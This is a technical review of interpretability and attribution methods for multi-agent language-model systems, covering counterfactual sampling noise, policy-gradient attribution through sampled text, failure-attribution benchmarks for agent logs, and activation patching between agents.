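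Shared noise is useful even to someone who accepts Beckers's argument, because it reduces the number of runs needed to estimate an average. The new instructions lower the success rate from 62% to 41%. If the analyst runs the system in pairs, once with each set of instructions, the difference in success within a pair has a variance of 0.48 with independent noise and 0.17 with shared Gumbel noise. With shared noise, she needs only about a third as many pairs for the same precision, and the estimate doesn't depend on any claim about individual runs.

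### Tokens or actions

A different objection is that the noise should not be attached to particular tokens. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The analyst asks what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. The noise recovered from the first choice makes the token "2" more likely, so the agent becomes more likely to face the lion even though it chose to hide from the bear.

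Their alternative introduces a variable $Y$ for the meaning of an action, such as cautious or courageous. They infer the noise in $Y$ from the original situation and the observed meaning, without using the action's tokens. They use this noise to predict the counterfactual meaning $y'$ in the new situation $s'$, and then choose among actions $a'$ according to

$$P(a'\mid y',s')=\frac{P(y'\mid s',a')\,P(a'\mid s')}{P(y'\mid s')}.$$

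Suppose that, facing the lion, the agent normally picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that only option 2 is courageous. If the counterfactual meaning is "cautious", the probabilities become 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Averaging over the noise in $Y$ restores the original probabilities, so the method agrees with ordinary interventions on average. The method requires only samples from the model.

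Pona and colleagues tested their method on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, after an intervention that shifted the model's activations from male to female biographies. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token-level noise. In a test on Reddit comments, they replaced the last token of the prompt, and the dominant emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with token-level noise. When another language model, rather than people, chose the categories, the rates were 27% and 54%, a narrower gap.

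These results show that the method preserves the meaning it conditions on, which is close to true by design. They don't establish that the profession would have stayed the same. If the intervention on gender pushes the model towards different jobs, an analyst looking for bias needs to see that change, and conditioning on the profession could hide it. Pona and colleagues checked that their method left the intended shift in pronouns largely intact. The approach also doesn't solve the identification problem, since $Y$ needs a noise model too, and it requires the analyst to choose categories. For messages between agents, "approves the payment" is probably a better category than any single token, but "mentions the invoice" might lead to a different counterfactual.

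### When the texts no longer line up

Token-level methods match noise by position, which works only while the two texts stay aligned. Suppose A originally wrote "Yes, pay it" and the counterfactual message begins "Yes, please". The next word should be "pay", but the noise at that position comes from the original "it" and favours that word. The noise still gives correct averages over many runs, but it no longer links each phrase to its original counterpart. Ravfogel and colleagues draw fresh noise once the counterfactual grows longer than the original, so any extra text is an ordinary new sample.

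Model calls can also become misaligned between the two runs. If a changed message leads A to make an additional search, the seventh call in the original run may correspond to the eighth in the counterfactual. Storing noise by agent and turn instead of by overall call order would prevent A's extra call from shifting B's noise. This wouldn't help if B itself took an extra turn, and someone would have to decide which of B's turns correspond across the two runs.

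Agents in the same system can have different vocabularies, because each uses its own noise. But differing vocabularies are a problem when the counterfactual replaces one model with another. "Invoice" might be one token for the original model and two for its replacement, and many tokens will have no counterpart. Pona and colleagues had a small version of this problem when the new situation in a game offered more options than the original. The noise for the extra options was undefined, so they set it to zero for the token-level comparison.

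A stand-in model can recover noise for text it didn't write. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) does this for student essays, to generate improved versions that stay close to the student's wording. It multiplies the recovered noise by an adjustable factor $\beta$, and larger values keep the new text closer to the essay. An analyst could use the same technique on messages from a commercial agent, but the recovered noise would depend on the stand-in's probabilities. Changing $\beta$ also changes the model being sampled. With fresh noise, for example, setting $\beta$ to 2 is equivalent to doubling the temperature. The result can still be a helpful example for a student, but it would no longer show what the original agent would have written.

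## Can gradient-based attribution pass through sampled text?

Backpropagation stops at a sampled token because a small change in the sender's activations usually leaves the token exactly as it was. In the two-agent example, let $s$ be the score that A's network gives "yes" relative to "no". The probability of "yes" is then the sigmoid

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

and a probability of 0.6 corresponds to $s\approx0.41$. With the noise difference $L$ from the Gumbel-max rule held fixed, A sends "yes" whenever $s+L>0$, so B's chance of success is a step:

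$$f(s,L)=\begin{cases}0.9 & \text{if } s+L>0\\ 0.2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Like the test suite in the checkout example, this step has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump. Backpropagation from B's output reaches the embedding of A's word, the vector that B's network looks up for that token. It stops there because looking up a vector by its token number has no derivative.

Over many runs, however, the success rate changes smoothly with $s$:

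$$J(s)=0.9\,\sigma(s)+0.2\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)=0.2+0.7\,\sigma(s),$$

$$J'(s)=0.7\times0.6\times0.4=0.168.$$

So the average of the derivatives is zero, while the derivative of the average is 0.168. The difference comes from the few runs in which a tiny change in $s$ flips the word. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the condition for swapping the average and the derivative: for every fixed value of the noise, the outcome must be a continuous function of the parameter, which a step function is not.

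Everything in A's network before the draw is differentiable, so the derivative of B's success rate with respect to any activation $h$ in A is $0.168\times\partial s/\partial h$. If $\partial s/\partial h = 2$, for example, the success rate rises by 0.336 per unit of $h$ for small changes in $h$.

### Estimating the derivative from samples

The exact calculation used B's success rate after both possible words. Nobody can list every possible message of several hundred tokens, but the derivative can be rewritten as an average that needs only samples. For a message $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and outcome $f(x)$,

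$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f]=\sum_x f(x)\,\nabla p(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)\big].$$

The middle step uses $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. The derivative of a log-probability is called the score function, so the result is called the score-function estimator. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it REINFORCE or the policy gradient. The analyst samples a message, observes the outcome, and multiplies the outcome by the derivative of the message's log-probability.

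In the example, the derivative of the log-probability is $1-0.6=0.4$ for "yes" and $-0.6$ for "no". Multiplying by B's success probability gives $0.9\times0.4=0.36$ for a run with "yes" and $0.2\times(-0.6)=-0.12$ for a run with "no". Their probability-weighted average is $0.6\times0.36-0.4\times0.12=0.168$, which is the correct value. But no single run gives a value close to 0.168, a run with "no" has the wrong sign, and the standard deviation is about 0.24.

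Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from the outcome leaves the average unchanged because the score function averages to zero. With $b=0.62$, the overall success rate, the two samples become $0.28\times0.4=0.112$ and $-0.42\times(-0.6)=0.252$, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.07. If an analyst sees only whether B succeeded, and not B's probability of succeeding, the standard deviation is higher, at about 0.30 without the baseline and 0.19 with it. To estimate 0.168 with a standard error of 10%, she would need about 130 runs with the baseline, compared with 17 if she knew B's probabilities.

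### What the estimator needs from the rest of the graph

Schulman and colleagues extended this from one random variable to any graph without cycles that mixes deterministic and random operations, which they call a stochastic computation graph. Suppose $\theta$ is some quantity in the graph, such as an activation in A, and the outcome is a sum of costs $c$. Their main theorem is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c c\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{w}\hat Q_w\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(w\mid\cdot)+\sum_{c}\frac{\partial c}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

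The first sum covers only the random nodes $w$ that $\theta$ can reach without passing through another random node, and $\hat Q_w$ is the total observed cost downstream of $w$. The second sum covers only the costs that $\theta$ can reach without passing through a random node.

This has a convenient consequence for groups of agents. An activation in A directly affects the tokens of A's own reply, including later ones that read it through attention. It affects B's tokens only through the sampled message. B's probabilities therefore never appear in the formula, and B can be a commercial model that returns only text, a search engine or a test suite. Schulman and colleagues point out that the functions beyond the random node needn't be differentiable or even known. (If A passed B its cached keys and values as well, B's tokens would depend on A's activations directly and would need terms of their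 own.)

In the checkout example, the estimator would need only A's probability of writing each threshold and the result of each test. But A has to write the correct threshold at least occasionally. If it does so in 1% of samples, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 runs will pass, in which case the estimated derivative will be zero.

### Why the noise grows

Schulman and colleagues note that the estimator's variance often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables. Suppose A's message contains 100 other two-way word choices, each made with even odds, that don't affect B. If an activation shifts the scores of all 101 choices equally, the true derivative is still 0.168. But each irrelevant choice adds a random $\pm0.5$ to the score function, and the estimator multiplies the whole sum by the outcome. With the 0.62 baseline, the standard deviation rises from 0.07 to about 1.7, and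 the number of runs needed for 10% precision rises from 17 to about 10,400.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) derives a general formula of this form, in which the variance is the average squared size of the score function times the variance of the outcome. Its proof assumes that the score function and the outcome are independent. This assumption holds for the irrelevant words here but not for the decisive one, whose derivative would be zero if the two were independent.

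More agents can make the problem worse in two ways. If the analyst studies a component that appears in every agent, perhaps because they share a model, the sum covers all their tokens. If she studies a component in A alone, the other agents add no terms, but each extra agent in the chain can weaken the signal. For example, if four more agents follow B and each scales the effect by 0.7, the derivative drops from 0.168 to 0.040. If the noise stays the same, reaching the same relative precision then takes about 17 times as many runs.

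One way to reduce variance is to multiply each token's score function only by the rewards that come after it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) shows that this works without introducing bias, because a token can't affect a reward the system has already received. It makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, as with a final answer or a test result. Averaging more runs reduces variance even then. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives a variance bound inversely proportional to the number of independent runs, so halving the standard error takes four times as many.

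The plain estimator can be inadequate even inside a single model. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train a model that chooses where to split text into tokens. With one sample per sequence, the estimator was too noisy for efficient learning, so the method needed variance reduction.

### Mixing the words instead of choosing one

A different approach is to replace the discrete choice with something smooth. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation keeps the scores and the Gumbel noise but replaces the maximum with a softmax:

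$$y_v=\frac{e^{(z_v+G_v)/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{(z_w+G_w)/\tau}}.$$

B then receives a weighted mixture of embeddings, $\sum_v y_v\,e_v$, instead of the embedding of one word. The parameter $\tau$ controls how mixed the result is. As $\tau$ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the word that Gumbel-max sampling would have chosen. Every step from A's activations to B's output now has a derivative, so ordinary backpropagation works.

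However, this is the derivative of a different system, in which A sends B a blend such as 70% "yes" and 30% "no". Even if B's success rate rose linearly from 0.2 for pure "no" to 0.9 for pure "yes", the relaxed derivative at $\tau=1$ would be about 0.115, almost a third below the correct 0.168. Lowering $\tau$ reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier, because the gradient then comes mostly from the rare draws where the two words nearly tie.

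Assuming that B's response follows a straight line is also optimistic. B has only read whole words, so nothing in its training determines how it should respond to a mixture. It might ignore the message, treat it as an unrelated word, or switch abruptly at some proportion. The problem is worse for longer messages, because A would have to write each new token after reading its own earlier mixtures.

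With the straight-through estimator, B reads the word A sampled, so the run stays realistic. Only the backward pass treats the word as if it were the vector of A's probabilities. If B's success rate changed linearly between the two words, the estimate would average the correct value, $0.7\times0.24=0.168$. But suppose B is confident after either word, so its success rate barely changes near a pure "yes" or a pure "no" and changes steeply only in between. If the slope is 0.1 at both ends, the estimate averages $0.1\times0.24=0.024$, a seventh of the correct value. The slope at a real word measures B's response to a slight mixture of the two words, which is again an input B has never received.

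Both relaxations also require B's weights and some way to match A's vocabulary to B's, and neither can pass through a tool that needs actual text. They might still suggest which activations to test, but the score-function estimator is the better choice for measuring an effect because its errors average out. (A system can also drop sampling altogether and exchange activations, but then it is a different system.)

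### Circuits behind an average outcome

The derivative describes the effect of small changes, whereas circuit researchers usually want to know what happens when they remove a component. These effects can differ a lot. Suppose restoring a component would raise A's probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.99, an increase of 4.19 in $s$. The derivative predicts a gain of $0.168\times4.19\approx0.70$, which would bring B's success rate to an impossible 132%. The true gain is $0.7\times0.39\approx0.27$. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, corrects this error by averaging the derivative along the path between the two settings. The average here is about 0.065, which gives the correct gain of $0.065\times4.19\approx0.27$.

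Combining integrated gradients with the score-function estimator would, in principle, extend circuit discovery to sampled text. Each edge $j$ in the network gets a switch $z_j$ between 0 and 1, and the value passing along the edge becomes

$$v_j(z)=z_j\,v_j(x)+(1-z_j)\,v_j(x'),$$

where $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ an altered one. A value of 1 leaves the edge intact and 0 replaces its value with the one from the altered prompt. Let $H_z$ be the network with the switches set to $z$, and let $D(y)$ measure the behaviour of interest in a generated text $y$, such as whether the final answer is right. Then

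$$\nabla_z\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim H_z}[D(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim H_z}\Big[D(y)\sum_t\nabla_z\log H_z(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

The analyst computes this at several evenly spaced settings between all switches off and all switches on, then averages the results to get each edge's attribution. If $D$ also depends directly on $z$, for example because it compares the altered network's probabilities with the original's, the gradient also includes the average of $\nabla_z D$, by Schulman and colleagues' theorem.

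This combination began as an informal proposal without an implementation. It is hard to put into practice because the analyst needs new samples at each setting of the switches, a rule for altering the prompt and every token the model writes, and software that can generate text from a network running halfway between two inputs.

A more basic objection is that long generations may be chaotic. If changing one early word sends the rest of the text in a different direction, a gradient may be a poor guide to what a component does. But the average outcome, like the 62% in the two-agent example, can be stable even when individual runs are unpredictable. A component's effect on that average may also be smooth even when the estimate of its gradient is very noisy. In that case, rerunning the system with and without the component may be more accurate. Reruns have to be repeated for each component, though,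 while one set of samples gives gradient estimates for all of them. Gradients are therefore more useful for choosing candidates among thousands of components, and reruns for testing the few that look important.

### Integrated Policy Gradient

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) implemented a related method for individual neurons and features. The method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), samples several solutions to a problem and computes each solution's advantage, which is its reward relative to the group's average. It multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the solution's log-probability with respect to the activations, and averages the result over ten points between zero and the original activations. The researchers then average the scores over a set of problems and pick the highest-scoring components. The reward is based on either a check of the final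 answer or a rating from a separate reward model.

They tested IPG mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmarks were school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500 and AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). In the main test, they multiplied the selected activations by a constant to see whether accuracy improved. For the Qwen model, the results were as follows:

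| Amplified components | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| Random neurons | 82.9% | 63.2% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| Most active neurons | 82.6% | 63.4% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Neurons from integrated gradients on fixed solutions | 82.9% | 64.4% | 13.3% | 29.3% |
| Neurons from IPG | 84.6% | 65.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Sparse features from IPG | 84.8% | 66.0% | 20.0% | 35.4% |

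The gain on science questions is the clearest. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers. Amplifying the most active neurons did just as well. The results for Llama were weaker. Amplifying the neurons IPG selected raised its GPQA score from 23.2% to 27.3%, but amplifying random neurons raised it to 27.8%.

Removing components gave stronger evidence. When Li and colleagues set the top IPG features to zero, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, while zeroing random features lowered it only to 59.8%. Zeroing the top IPG features lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, only from 12.1 to 10.8. They also zeroed random groups of neurons and recorded which groups hurt accuracy the most. For the Qwen model, about 30% of the neurons found this way were also among IPG's top choices, compared with 9% for the next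 best attribution method and 6% for random selection. This is a substantial improvement, though most of the neurons on the two lists still differed.

In an ablation, the policy gradient without integration raised accuracy to 64.6% on MATH-500 and 16.7% on AIME, and adding integration raised it to 65.8% and 20.0%. Li and colleagues report that the gradients are noisy with ten problems or fewer and become more reliable with 20 or more. The accuracies they list hardly show this, since amplification gave 83.2% on GSM8K with either 10 or 20 problems.

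The formula has two gaps as written. It counts an activation's effect on the token chosen in the same pass, but Schulman and colleagues' theorem would also include its effect on later tokens through attention. The proof that the scores add up to the full change in expected reward requires sampling new solutions at each point along the path, but the working formula appears to score the same solutions at every point. Li and colleagues list two other limitations, the coarse rewards and the use of one scaling factor for all components. IPG also ranks components without finding the connections between them, so it does not identify a circuit.

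### Has anyone done this across agents?

No published study appears to have used policy gradients to find circuits that span several agents, although the mathematics extends to them. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) covers systems such as a planner followed by a solver and a critic. If every agent receives the same final reward, multiplying that reward by an agent's own score function gives the correct gradient on average. The paper uses this gradient to train agents, but an analyst could take it with respect to A's activations instead of its weights, as IPG does for a single model.

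*GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing method, and it computes a separate gradient for each agent's output instead of differentiating through the sampled text. It takes the gradient of the output's probability with respect to the embeddings of the messages the agent received, and uses the gradient's size as the weight of the connection. By default it keeps only the strongest incoming message for each output, then repeats the calculation for the agent that wrote that message. The resulting chain shows which messages each agent's wording was sensitive to, but not how an activation in the first agent affected the last one's answer.

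A language model then uses these chains, along with written feedback on errors, to rewrite the agents' prompts. On 100 dialogues about booking hotels, trains and similar services, a Qwen-3-32B system with the original prompts tracked all the user's requirements correctly in 28.9% of turns. One version of the method raised this figure to 54.4%. With Llama-3.3-70B, the same version raised it from 24.3% to 28.6%, but the rate of fully successful dialogues fell from 57% to 7%. Better prompts are only indirect evidence for the attributions, because the model that rewrote them also had the written feedback.

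*TRACE* (2026) adds numerical attribution scores to TextGrad-style written feedback, but a language model estimates these scores, so they aren't derivatives either.

### Explaining one fixed text

Explaining a text that already exists doesn't require passing gradients through the sampling step. Every token is known, so an analyst can ask how each part of the text affected the probability of later parts.

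Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE. Their attribution graph differs from the one in circuit tracing, since its nodes are tokens or sentences instead of features. CAGE starts with any existing method that scores the direct influence of earlier sentences on a later one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each sentence's incoming influences add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these direct influences, the total influence along all paths is

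$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a prompt contains a request and a document, and the model writes a note followed by an answer. The note depends 0.8 on the request and 0.2 on the document. The answer depends 0.1 on the request, 0.3 on the document and 0.6 on the note. If we count only direct influence, the document seems three times as important to the answer as the request. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the note, which gives the request $0.1+0.6\times0.8=0.58$ and the document $0.3+0.6\times0.2=0.42$.

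Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct influence alone on four Llama and Qwen models, using five scoring methods and three sets of tasks. In one test they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured how evenly the attributions covered the relevant ones. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. In other tests they deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences and measured how far the probability of the original output fell, and CAGE did better in all of them.

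Multiplying influences along a path can still give credit to the wrong source. If the note contains a price from the request and a date from the document, and the answer uses only the date, CAGE still assigns most of the note's influence to the request. Dropping negative scores also removes any sentence that made a later one less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made results worse, but in a group of agents, a sentence with a negative score might be the only objection anyone raised.

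*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) presents AttriCoT, which measures influence by deleting one unit of text, such as a sentence, at a time from the prompt or the reasoning. After each deletion, it runs a forward pass over the remaining text and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. A linear regression turns these measurements into a score for each pair of units. A text with 100 units needs about 100 forward passes and no new text, while resampling 100 continuations for each of 100 sentences would require generating 10,000 texts.

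Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five sets of questions. They removed the units that each method ranked highest and measured how much the log-probability of a later unit fell. AttriCoT almost always produced larger falls than the attention-masking method from *Thought Anchors*, although the two were about equal on logic puzzles. The test favours AttriCoT because it measures nearly the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. Removing one unit at a time can miss a fact that the text states twice. A version that also removed random pairs of units did slightly better in most cases.

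CAGE and AttriCoT both leave out the texts the model might have written instead. They therefore need less compute, and they suit a reader who wants to know why the model wrote a particular message. But a drop in the probability of the original wording doesn't measure how much the outcome changes. Suppose deleting a sentence halves the probability that the model writes "The answer is 19", and the lost probability goes to "So we get 19". AttriCoT would record a fall of $\log 2\approx0.69$ in the total log-probability, before dividing by the number of tokens, even though the answer is still 19. Conversely, a small drop in probability could mean that the model occasionally writes a different command that deletes a file.

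The score-function estimator multiplies the gradient of each sampled text's log-probability by the outcome, then averages over many texts. A fixed-text analysis could compute the same gradient, but it leaves out the outcome and the averaging. In the two-agent example, a fixed-text analysis of a run with "yes" would give 0.4 as the rate at which raising $s$ increases the message's log-probability. That rate would be the same even if "yes" made B fail every time.

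## How can a fault found in the system's log be traced to circuits inside one model call?

When a run fails, an analyst can first use the log to find the agent and step that determined the outcome, and confirm her choice by changing that step and rerunning what follows. She can then apply circuit methods only to the model call that produced the step, which avoids examining every activation in every agent.

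Narrowing down the fault first reduces the number of attribution graphs needed. If each of the 66 steps in an average run from Canale and Soulis's benchmark were a 500-token reply, explaining every token would take 33,000 graphs, compared with 500 for a single step. If resampling shows that one sentence determined the outcome, a few dozen may be enough.

Choosing the wrong call at the first level undermines the circuit analysis at the second. Suppose A sends "no", B fails, and the analyst blames B. Attribution graphs for B's call may correctly show the word "no" contributing to a wrong answer. But B fails in 80% of runs after a "no", so the graphs describe its normal behaviour and don't explain why A sent that word. Much of the influence in the graphs comes from the tokens of A's message, which could prompt the analyst to go back and examine A. The procedure works less well when no single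 step is decisive, for instance when many messages each contribute a little to the failure.

### Labels for what went wrong

A taxonomy of failures can suggest where to look. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks into 14 failure modes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Experts developed the modes by analysing traces, and a language model then labelled a larger set, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) lists the three broad categories of failure: system design issues, such as missing stopping conditions; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and inadequate verification of results.

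The events these labels describe don't necessarily cause failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs with Gemini 3 Flash and found that agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. The difference was larger for incorrect verification, which occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap may follow from the definition, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has verified it incorrectly.

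Some types of failure are also too rare to study without a large collection of logs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 specific labels. A sample of 50 runs contained all the broader categories but only 81% of the specific labels. The rarest labels included sycophancy and misread tool output, which are good candidates for circuit analysis.

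### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can find the responsible step. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. The mistake is a decisive error if

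$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big)=0.$$

If there are several, the earliest counts as the answer.

This definition treats the corrected run as having one fixed outcome, although the verdict could differ between reruns. It also adjusts later actions "to ensure correctness", but agents can make new mistakes in a real rerun.

The dataset contains 184 failed logs from 127 systems. Of these, 126 came from agent teams assembled by an algorithm, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. The labels are judgements about what a correction would have done, so a method's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the experts.

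In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault but only 14.2% for identifying the step where the fault occurred. On the hand-designed system's longer logs, the best step accuracy was 8.77%.

Newer methods have improved on this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which works backwards from the point where the failure becomes visible. A language model reconstructs which steps used information from which others, then marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress. The model then has at most four candidates and judges which one, if repaired, would have prevented the failure.

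In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted recent models to name the step. The table shows these results alongside those of EMFA and CHIEF, an earlier method that ranks errors using a causal graph.

| Method | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated |
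|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 28 and 63 logs, about half of the full dataset. With 28 logs, one answer changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. EMFA also includes rules for assigning responsibility, for example between the author of a plan and the agent that carried it out, so some of its accuracy may come from matching the experts' conventions.

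Even with the best of these methods, an analyst who trusted the first answer would examine the wrong call in about 60% of the hand-designed system's failures. Better logs should help, since according to Zheng and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that complete execution traces can substantially improve accuracy. Some answers counted as wrong may also be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations, and found that models did well when several of their sampled answers were scored against multiple expert views.

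### Confirming the step, and the missing second level

EMFA's final check uses a language model to reason about a hypothetical repair. A stronger check makes the repair and runs the system again, as Canale and Soulis did. *DoVer* (2025) tests diagnoses drawn from logs this way. It edits a message from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and replays the run from that point. This confirmed or refuted most of its hypotheses. But *DoVer* needs a framework that can restore saved states, relies partly on a language model to judge progress, and can't repair a failure caused by a missing tool. An intervention can reject a wrong candidate, but it can't find the right one if it wasn't proposed at the first level.

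No published study appears to have traced a failure from a multi-agent log to a circuit. Most of the logs in Who&When can't be used for this, because they come from algorithm-generated teams whose agents all used GPT-4o, and its weights aren't public. An open-weight model could process the same recorded context, but any circuits found would be that model's, not GPT-4o's. A suitable benchmark would need open-weight agents, saved states and faults that researchers planted at known steps.

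Zheng and colleagues applied interpretability methods at the first level, to the model reading the log. They trained probes on small open models to predict, from the activations at the end of each step, whether that step was decisive. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of algorithm-generated logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. They conclude that these models encode more about the failure than appears in their answers. However, only the probes were trained on labelled logs, so they could have exploited regularities such as how early mistakes tend to occur. Either way, the activations come from the model reading the log, so they don't explain why the failing agent made its mistake.

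### From a message to the receiver's activations

The closest existing bridge between the levels is *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, which Meng, Yu and colleagues released in September 2026. It starts with a message and tests how much of the message's effect the analyst can reproduce by changing activations in the agent that received it. The task, earlier conversation and receiving model stay the same across three runs:

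1. In the original-message run, the receiver reads the message. The researchers record its activations and its score for each candidate answer.
2. In the reference run, they remove the message or shuffle its tokens, and record the scores again.
3. In the activation-replacement run, they keep the reference input but overwrite selected activations with their values from the original-message run.

The score $F(o)$ is the log-probability of answer $o$. For two answers, let $D=F(o_1)-F(o_2)$ be the difference between their scores. The recovery ratio compares the average effect of the replacement with the average effect of the message:

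$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{act}}-D_{\text{ref}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{msg}}-D_{\text{ref}}]}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the replacement reproduced the whole average effect, and a negative ratio means it moved the scores in the opposite direction.

The ratio $\rho$ can equal 1 even when the replacement changes every answer. Meng and colleagues give an example with two tasks, where $D=-2$ in both reference runs. The message raises $D$ to −1 in the first task and to 1 in the second, while the replacement raises it to 1 and −1. The average effect is 2 in both cases, so $\rho=1$. But the receiver picks the answer with the higher score, so in both tasks the replacement leads it to a different answer than the message does.

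They therefore also give a condition for individual answers. Let $\text{gap}$ be the chosen answer's lead over the runner-up in the original-message run, and let $\text{err}$ be the largest change in any score difference between that run and the replacement run. If

$$\text{err}<\text{gap},$$

both runs give the same answer. For example, if the chosen answer leads by 2 and no difference changes by more than 1.5, it still leads by at least 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an error that widens the lead does no harm. Anyone with the scores needed to check it can also see directly whether the answer changed. The theorem is more useful for explaining why the replacement can preserve a decision without reproducing the scores exactly.

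The main test used 240 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages. The receiver chose between two supplied answers. When a message had changed the receiver's answer, replacing the activations reproduced the new answer in 97.81% of cases for Gemma 3 4B and 96.73% for Qwen3-4B. Activation changes from a different message about the same question, scaled to the same size, did so in 41.07% of cases for Gemma and 55.06% for Qwen.

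Messages rarely changed the answer. For Qwen3-4B, 5.70% of them corrected an answer and 1.20% introduced an error, so the 96.73% represents only about 90 changed answers. The comparison with another message is good evidence that the activations carried content specific to the original message. But the 41% and 55% aren't chance levels, because two messages about the same question can favour the same answer.

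### Is this a circuit?

The location of the replaced activations probably explains much of the high recovery. On 2Wiki, Meng and colleagues replaced activations at the last token before the answer, where the network predicts the answer, in six layers spread from 15% to 90% of the network's depth. At the deepest of these layers, with only a tenth of the network left, the activation may already nearly determine the answer, so restoring it should almost always restore the answer.

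In an extreme version of this, they prove that if the original and reference messages occupy the same positions, restoring every activation from the message onwards in a single layer reproduces the scores exactly. This follows from the structure of the network, so it doesn't depend on understanding how the network uses the message.

On a synthetic task, the researchers replaced activations at different token positions and recovered far fewer answers than on 2Wiki. Several agents shared a passage that supported a wrong answer, while another agent had evidence for the right one. The researchers shuffled the message in the reference run and restored activations at fixed tokens between the message and the answer prefix, in layers at the same six depths. This reproduced only 16.39% of changed answers for Gemma 3 4B, 1.33% for Qwen3-4B and 4.88% for Qwen3-8B. One likely reason is that the answer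 tokens can attend directly to the shuffled message, bypassing the restored positions. The task and the reference also differed from those on 2Wiki, so the results don't isolate the effect of where activations were replaced.

*Social Circuits* replaces whole activation vectors, each containing thousands of numbers, without separating the attention heads or features that contribute to them, so it doesn't isolate a circuit in the usual sense. The experiments show that information from the message passes through certain places in the receiver, but not how the receiver extracts or uses it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a smaller set of activations with the same effect remains an open problem. An analyst could next patch individual heads, or build an attribution graph for the answer token as Guo and colleagues did for retrieved documents.

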